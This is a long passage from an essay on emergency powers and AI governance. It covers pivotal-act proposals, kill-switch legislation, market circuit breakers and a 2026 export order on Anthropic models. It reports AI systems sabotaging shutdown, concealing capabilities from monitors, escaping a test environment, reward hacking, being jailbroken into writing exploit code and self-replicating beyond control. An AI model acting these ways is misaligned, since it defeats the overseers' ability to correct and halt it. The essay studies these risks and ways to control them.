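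Somebody therefore has to prevent this while few actors have AGI. Yudkowsky knew of no way to do so without AGI. If there were one, people could use it straight away. He concluded that the first developers would have to use their own AGI, and align it, or make it do what they intend, well enough that it could carry out this one act without killing everyone.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant it only as a placeholder, to show roughly how powerful and how politically unacceptable a real pivotal act would be. He said that it would need far too much alignment work and that he had an easier act in mind. Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

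Yudkowsky's reasoning resembles Schmitt's. He argues that the danger is extreme, that ordinary politics would never permit the remedy, and that somebody has to act anyway. He does not claim that the developer would stand above the law. His premises show at most that somebody must stop the other projects. Showing that this should be whoever builds AGI first would require a further argument.

### Critch's objections and the replies

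The AI researcher Andrew Critch attacked this gap in two posts. In the first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he says he had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, though he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". But he doesn't think it follows that the group must shut the others down itself. Well before it has AGI, he argues, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

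Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to sabotage its rivals needs staff who are willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own staff will start to suspect colleagues who question the plan. Once the company has a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop it. Rivals will hear of the plan from people who change jobs, and they will race harder because they fear for their own safety.

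Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous AI by force in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that destroy hardware, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. His second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes a hypothetical worldwide network of pulse emitters that disables any equipment running a rogue AI. Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed or installed part of it. He considers the process safer because it changes the world piece by piece and alarms people less.

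Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had written about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". This is a good reply, since sharing an act among many institutions does not make it voluntary for the people subjected to it. But Critch's distinction still matters. A state that installs emitters on its own territory may have to answer to its courts and voters, while a company that destroys chips abroad is not accountable in this way to the people it harms.

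Another reply is that institutions may fail to act. A commenter on Critch's first post wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who consider pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations aren't worried about AI, and giving the job to the United Nations is no use if nobody can persuade it to care. If extinction were otherwise certain, few people would want a developer with a safe remedy to do nothing. But the developer itself would be judging that the institutions had failed and that its own AI was safe, and it would have strong motives to believe both. A company that had planned for years to act alone might also have done little to help the institutions succeed.

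A second commenter questioned a premise that Critch had accepted, suggesting that the first safe project might protect people without shutting anyone down, for example by developing vaccines against engineered viruses or deterring attacks. If such defences work, nobody needs a pivotal act.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful and well-meaning developers would face a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each of them could publish the discovery. If just one thinks that publishing would do more good than harm, the world learns how to make the virus, even if all the others disagree.

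Suppose that ten developers could each carry out a pivotal act, that the act would in fact be a mistake, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it right. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one acts is therefore about 40 per cent, although each of them is right 95 per cent of the time. Requiring more of them to agree makes the mistake much less likely:

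| How many of the ten must judge the act right | Chance that the mistaken act goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 6 (a majority) | about 3 in a million |

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If ten developers each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good act, at least one would block it about 40 per cent of the time.

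These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Developers read the same research and fear the same rivals, so they may well make the same mistakes. In that case, the chance that at least one of them acts by mistake is less than 40 per cent, but a second opinion also catches fewer errors. A vote among ten developers still leaves out everyone else whom the result would affect.

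### Dictatorship or usurpation?

A developer that carried out a pivotal act would not fit either of Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship. It would not be a commissarial dictator, because nobody with the legal power to authorize such an act has asked a company to destroy other people's computers. Like a sovereign dictator, it could claim to act for the people, or even for humanity, but unlike the deputies of the French Convention, it would not have been elected.

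Some defenders of pivotal acts promise that the developer would only end the immediate danger, then leave the future to some fairer process rather than impose its own values. This limited purpose resembles that of a commissarial dictator, but it does not make up for the fact that nobody appointed the developer. Hobbes's question is also relevant: could the people assemble and dismiss the developer without its consent? They probably could not if its AI could disable any computer in the world, so they would have to trust the developer to keep its promise, much as Locke's subjects trusted a good prince.

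*Political Theology* does not give the developer a better claim to authority. If the act succeeded, the developer would, like Schmitt's sovereign, have decided both that there was an emergency and what to do about it, and perhaps nobody could reverse the decision. But Schmitt denied that force alone creates authority, and the developer would have nothing else. Locke's word for this is usurpation, which he defined as exercising a power that someone else has a right to. Locke's idea of prerogative would not justify the act either, because the people entrust that power to the executive, not to anyone with the means to act.

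A developer could still plead necessity, like someone who pulls down a neighbour's house to stop a fire. The developer would then be accepting that the law applied and that a court should decide whether the danger was real and the damage justified. To make that plea sincerely, it would have to remain subject to the court's authority, which is hard to reconcile with an act that must overpower anyone who objects.

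### Yudkowsky's case for lawful force

Yudkowsky now argues publicly for a treaty. In *TIME* magazine in 2023 he called for an international ban on further escalation of AI, backed if necessary by airstrikes on rogue datacentres. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) returns to the subject after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He proposes that countries collect the specialised chips used for large AIs in a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision. He admits that this means force, but people can predict and avoid it, as they can avoid prison by paying their taxes.

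He argues that unlawful violence would not work. If one researcher or company stopped, others would carry on, and a superhuman AI built in Iceland would be just as deadly to people elsewhere. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as evidence that countries can slow a dangerous technology without a world dictatorship.

This changes his emphasis, but he has not clearly withdrawn his 2021 argument. He already believed then that nobody could save the world without AGI, so he concedes nothing by saying that a firebomb can't. His practical objection to unlawful force would not apply to a developer whose AI could make that force succeed, but his point about predictability still would, because the owners of the melted chips would have had no rule to obey.

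Critch's experience with politicians gives his position some support. When people proposing a national halt to new datacentres asked his opinion, he told them that a machine superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a datacentre abroad. They later added a restriction on GPU exports, and he writes that politicians can be more sensible than he once believed.

A commenter on the post objects that lawful force and state force are not the same. States can be capricious, and when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it based its claim to be in the right on norms that the king was violating. The treaty has a related weakness. Yudkowsky would have the United States and China warn North Korea to shut down an unmonitored datacentre and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. If North Korea had never signed the treaty, the strike would be predictable, but North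 Korea would hardly regard it as law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

No developer has carried out a pivotal act, but in February 2026 President Trump accused Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, of trying to dictate how the American military fights its wars. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

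In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

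The courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the wider bans. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a proper hearing. She also pointed out that one of Hegseth's threats treated the company as a danger to national security, while the other treated it as essential to national security. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

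On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive if it can manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, and the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

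On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

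Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, and it gives the government a good reason to buy from someone else. On the appeals court's reading, it is also a lawful reason to keep Claude out of military systems. But it is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

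Anthropic's refusal was not a decision on the exception. The company did not declare an emergency or suspend any law, and the Pentagon could still do whatever the law allowed with other suppliers' models. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If only one company had a usable model, its refusal would come closer to a veto over policy, although a legislature could still pass a law to compel the company to comply.

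The government appealed to urgency to justify designating Anthropic without advance notice. Judge Lin found no urgency, while the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. In April the appeals court had also refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage military procurement "during an active military conflict". Posner and Vermeule would expect this deference. But both courts examined whether Hegseth had stayed within his statutory powers, which would have been pointless if his decision were free of legal limits.

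### The September proposal and the antitrust waiver

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Competition law makes this difficult because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can harm customers much as price fixing does. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

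The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, since each company is free to say publicly that slower development would be safer. Even a well-intentioned agreement may be illegal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its members could refuse to bid competitively because competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

Governments can make exceptions by law. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

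| | What the developer does | Whose permission it needs | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to supply | Withholds its own product | Nobody's, unless a law compels it to supply | The legislature, while the customer can go elsewhere |
| Asking for an exemption | Asks to do something the law may forbid | The government's | The government, by saying no |
| Carrying out a pivotal act | Destroys or disables what belongs to others | The owners' or a lawful authority's, which it does not seek | Possibly nobody |

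An agreed slowdown is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act, and it is less exposed to the unilateralist's curse because several companies have to agree first. But the companies would be deciding for everyone else, and they could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the terms. If the companies went ahead without permission, they might be breaking the law too, but a court could still fine them and order them to compete.

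## Emergencies too fast for human decision, and responses approved in advance

A court needs days to fine a company or order it to change course, and even a president needs some minutes to hear what has happened and give an order. Software can do serious damage in less time, such as placing thousands of trades or breaking into hundreds of computers before anybody notices. If harm spreads that fast, nobody will decide how to respond until it is over, unless somebody has done so beforehand. Holmes wanted rehearsed rules because people make mistakes under pressure, but in these emergencies people have no time to decide at all.

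*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that people could lose control of some AI systems faster than they can make decisions. For accidents, such as AI agents that drive one another into a spiral, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset. For an AI that deliberately resists control, it recommends escalating steps that officials authorise, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to a fixed response. Neither recommendation covers an AI that is both hostile and too fast for officials to authorise a response, which might also occur.

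### The parts of a pre-authorised response

A pre-authorised response is an emergency measure that somebody approves before the event and that people or machines carry out once a stated trigger occurs. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and fears that some of them might copy themselves to outside computers. Its rule could have five parts:

- The trigger: an agent contacts more than fifty unapproved machines within a minute.
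- The action: the data centre cuts its outside connections but keeps its machines running, so that the evidence survives.
- The override: two duty engineers acting together may cancel the cut, and the agents have no means of doing so.
- The restart: the head of security may restore the connections after finding the cause.
- The review: an outside inspector examines every cut, including the false alarms, and can order the company to change the trigger.

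An action approved in advance may not be enough to stop an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, lists six places where somebody could halt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply. Halting it at one may leave work running at another, and can't recall a message or payment the agent has already sent. The override and the stop command also need protection from impostors. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

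Setting the trigger means accepting some false alarms. Suppose a trigger monitors 1,000 AI systems and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of going off wrongly for each one. It will produce a false alarm about every ten days, or about 365 in ten years. If one real emergency comes in that time, the trigger is worth having as long as it prevents more than 365 times the harm of a false alarm. That is easy to achieve if a false alarm closes one account for five minutes. It is much harder if a false alarm sets off Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures, which include shutting down power supplies that life-support equipment depends on.

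### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index. It used a program that sold regardless of price or time. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price of the contracts fell more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

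No market-wide rule of this kind covered individual shares, and many kept falling. Over the next quarter of an hour, some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 998 points, about 9 per cent, but most prices had recovered by 3:00. In a joint report, the two federal market regulators counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

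The exchanges did have a market-wide halt, adopted after the crash of October 1987. It required a fall of 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have stopped trading. Its designers had evidently not foreseen a crash that was over within half an hour.

| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt in force in May 2010 | The Dow falls 10% | Up to an hour's halt, but none after 2:30 p.m. |
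| Single-share pause, from June 2010 | A share moves 10% within five minutes | Five-minute pause |
| Price bands, from April 2013 | A share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | No trades outside the band, then a five-minute pause |
| Market-wide halt, from April 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes for each of the first two, and the rest of the day for the third |

The single-share pauses soon produced false alarms. The first, on 16 June 2010, stopped trading in the Washington Post Company after mistaken trades at about double the market price. The price bands were introduced partly to fix this problem. They block trades at absurd prices, and trading pauses only if the price stays at the limit, so one typing error no longer stops trading in a share.

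Later halts exposed other weaknesses. On 24 August 2015 prices dropped at the opening, and the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of its shares were not trading. The exchanges changed how they restart trading afterwards. In June 2024 a technical fault in the published bands led to halts in about 40 shares, and Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, briefly appeared to have lost 99.97 per cent of its value.

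In China, a rule for halting share trading probably made the market's falls worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

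The American market-wide halt has done better. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, for 15 minutes each time. These were not false alarms, because prices were collapsing, although nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Regulators had introduced the bands and the new market-wide halt as trials, and made the bands permanent only in 2019 and the halt only in 2022. An exchange can learn this way because a mistaken pause does little harm and most bad trades can be cancelled afterwards, but perhaps neither is true of an AI emergency.

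### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

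The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of these steps, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
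- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens in structured testing. Only the second requires that someone has been harmed, so the government could sometimes act before a disaster. The fourth is so broad that it might cover an agent that books the wrong flight to save money. But the list covers a model that is dangerous because of how people could use it only after someone has used it that way.

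In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the office of Rep. Ted Lieu justifies the bill with two recent cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and in June the Commerce Department issued an order against two Anthropic models. The power to order a shutdown probably would not have covered either case, because it excludes testing and requires an incident.

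A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

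The bill does not provide for orders to expire or specify when a company may switch its system back on. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a company could argue that a permanent shutdown goes too far. But after the 60 days, it would have no clear way to challenge an order that remained in force after the danger had passed. The National Emergencies Act at least requires presidents to renew their emergencies every year.

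The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte from the same month, shows how Congress could fix this. It would let the secretary of commerce act before any incident, after finding an imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of such a risk. The bill's weak point is that no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims.

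The House had not passed the Kill Switch Act by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If it does not, the bill will lapse.

Even if the act passes, it will not solve the problem of speed. It names in advance who may decide, but that person must still learn of the incident, consult two colleagues and make a finding. That might take hours, which would be fast enough for a model that has been deceiving its monitors for a month but not for one that is spreading now. In the fastest cases, only the act's requirement that the company have a switch would help, and only if the company had connected the switch to an automatic trigger.

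### Britain and South Korea

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a British cybersecurity bill so that ministers could gain "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text. Computer Weekly reported that the powers would apply when an AI system poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, so ministers could act before an incident. According to TechRound, operators would receive notice where possible, could challenge an order in the High Court and would have to take part in emergency exercises. The government had not backed the amendment. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the wider bill had reached the House of Lords by August.

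South Korea already has a power of this kind. Under a law on "intelligent informatization", the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and no institution was set up to use it.

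| | What must happen first | Must the company have a switch? | How a shutdown ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | A covered incident | Yes | The bill does not say |
| FRONTIER Act (US, proposed) | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | No separate duty in the emergency section | It lapses after 45 or 90 days unless renewed |
| Sobel's amendment (UK, proposed) | An AI emergency | Yes, for data centres | The operator puts monitoring and safeguards in place |
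| Emergency shutdown (South Korea, in force) | Imminent harm to life or body | No | The law does not say |

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

*The Law of Stop* also examines what has happened when AI caused harm. Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one independently. Perez fixed the questions and the procedure for settling disagreements before resolving the full set. Removing the cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

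In 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers made 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system made the other 32. Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in principle in every case. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, something needed to stop it was missing, and in 506 of these it was legal or institutional authority, not technology.

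The pattern is reversed for the emergencies that matter most here. The missing element was legal in only 20 per cent of cases where the harm was physical, and in only 14 per cent of cases where the system acted on its own over several steps. A law that gives a minister the power to stop such systems will achieve little if nobody has built the means to do so. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly found, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, that most plans for halting dangerous AI depend on tools that are far from ready, such as controls built into chips. They argue that governments must develop these tools before they need them.

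The 80 per cent figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that people fail to stop, because the database collects things that went wrong and may omit systems that somebody stopped quietly in time. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also treated the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by convention, which raises the legal share considerably. Most of the cases involved slow harms such as misinformation or biased scoring, and only about 10 per cent involved systems acting on their own, so the study contains little evidence about emergencies that last minutes.

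Perez then surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, concern an AI system that is already running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. The survey does not cover every country and leaves out laws on particular activities such as driving. Regulators have halted some AI systems under such laws.

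### Promises by AI developers

Where there is little law, the AI companies' own promises matter more. The main developers have published policies that commit them to holding back or delaying a model if it reaches some level of danger. According to Perez, none of these policies provides for halting a model already in use.

Companies do sometimes hold back. Perez cites two delays that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In February it rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. In April it froze the environments in which it trains its models by trial and error. Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and Google, so the delays were presumably expensive. But it announced neither when it happened, so outsiders could not judge whether it was keeping its promises.

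Promises can also become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The July 2026 version describes three scenarios for what competitors are doing and promises delay in only two. This is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But the promise now also depends on Anthropic's judgment of what its rivals are doing, which is hard for outsiders to check.

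Even if a company never changes its promise, it still judges whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that a model under development had reached this level in hacking. It isolated the model and paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing it. That may have been sensible, but OpenAI had written the trigger, judged whether the model met it and chosen the response. Kelsen's objection to a president who reviews his own decrees applies here too.

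### Who decides when nobody has time to?

Schmitt's sovereign decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. When the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds, nobody made either decision at the time. The people who wrote the rule that triggered the pause had made both months or years earlier, without knowing who would be selling or why. They were not sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because a regulator supervised them and others could change the rule.

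Schmitt could reply that the real decision belongs to whoever can switch the rule off, as the Chinese regulator did in January 2016. He would be partly right, because someone must be able to cancel a false alarm and decide when it is safe to restart, and no formula will settle every such case. Someone must also deal with dangers that no trigger describes, like the crash that the 10 per cent rule missed. But this is again the weak claim that law must leave someone discretion. A legislature can still give the override to one body and the restart to another, and require both to give reasons to a court.

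Some engineers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. Perez points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which a system runs until somebody orders it to stop. An official would have to confirm every week or month that there was no emergency, instead of having to declare one. Schmitt thought the sovereign also decides whether the situation is normal, and here that decision would become a routine task. The official could close down a company by doing nothing, so a refusal to renew would need reasons and a right of appeal as much as an order to stop does.

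## Would an AI emergency prove Schmitt right or wrong?

No AI emergency has yet endangered a state's existence, so Schmitt's theory has not been tested in one. The nearest real case came in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued an order that cut off all users' access to two AI models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

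Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the Commerce Department regularly sends such secret letters to chip exporters but had never sent one so broad. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user receives answers but never the model itself.

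Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the former White House adviser David Sacks for the government's version, in which officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

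Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

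On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's notice procedure, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

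Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on the release of future models.

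### Two readings of the order

Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* reads these events as Schmitt might have. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The essay argues that the government kept its freedom to decide each case as it liked by declining to make a general rule. It then used that freedom against one named company, without a published standard, and left comparable models alone.

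This describes the manner of the order well but exaggerates its break with the law. The clause that Perez quotes from the executive order states only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Trump had not given up the powers he held under other laws, so Lutnick did not suspend any law by using one of them. A health inspector who closes a single restaurant also acts against a named target, but that does not make the inspector sovereign. The Schmittian reading also overlooks how much Lutnick relied on Anthropic. The company had to switch the models off, and its engineers built the filter that allowed him to lift the controls.

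On the legal reading, Lutnick used a power that Congress had given his department, but used it badly. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible but the letter "standardless". He also noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, celebrated the order. People could contest the order, and it was no longer in effect eighteen days later.

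But the order ended through a bargain, not a judgment. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) records that Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government instead of going to court. A company that has just lost its best product may give in long before a judge can rule on whether it had to. The government also obtained promises about future models, although the executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. The legal reading shows that a remedy existed but does little to explain why the company most affected did not use it.

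The order supports the weak claim, that law must leave someone discretion. Congress had not written export law with chatbots in mind, and an official stretched it to cover them. The order does not support the strong claim, that the decision is free of all legal limits. Lutnick relied on a statute, and if the statute did not cover what he did, he acted unlawfully. A disputed jailbreak also hardly threatened the state's existence.

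### Three hypothetical emergencies

Suppose Congress has passed the law that Martijn Rasser, a former AI executive, proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Under this law, an independent agency can review an acute threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The order lapses unless the agency justifies it in writing within 30 days, and a court can review it. Criminals then use a new model to disable hospital computers across the country. The agency confirms the threat in two days and restricts the model, and a court upholds the restriction but narrows it.

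The weak claim still holds, because the agency had to judge how serious the threat was and choose a remedy. The strong claim is harder to defend, since officials stayed within legal limits during a grave danger and the limits did no harm. Schmitt could reply that a danger the law had provided for was never an exception. But on that view, legislators could reduce the number of exceptions by providing for more kinds of danger in law.

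Suppose that an AI system learns to forge the digital signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software updates. No statute covers this. The homeland security secretary orders every large data centre to disconnect for three days, though she has no legal power to do so. The operators obey, and engineers use the time to replace the signatures.

The case would be about as good evidence for the weak claim as we could find. It would not prove the strong claim, though many people would think it did, because the operators' obedience shows only that they trusted the secretary or feared the alternative. The response of Congress and the courts over the following months would be better evidence. If Congress passed an act to protect her from prosecution, and courts compensated a clinic that had lost its patients' records, they would be treating her order as illegal but excused by the danger,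 a view Locke would have recognised. The strong claim would fit only if judges held that her decision had needed no legal basis at all, and even then they would be laying down a rule about whose decisions count.

In the last case, AI agents have copied themselves to computers in sixty countries and keep moving to new ones. The president orders a shutdown and everybody obeys, but the agents keep running. Something like this could begin with an open model, which anybody can download. Lawfare warns that policymakers may have no way to undo the release of such a model.

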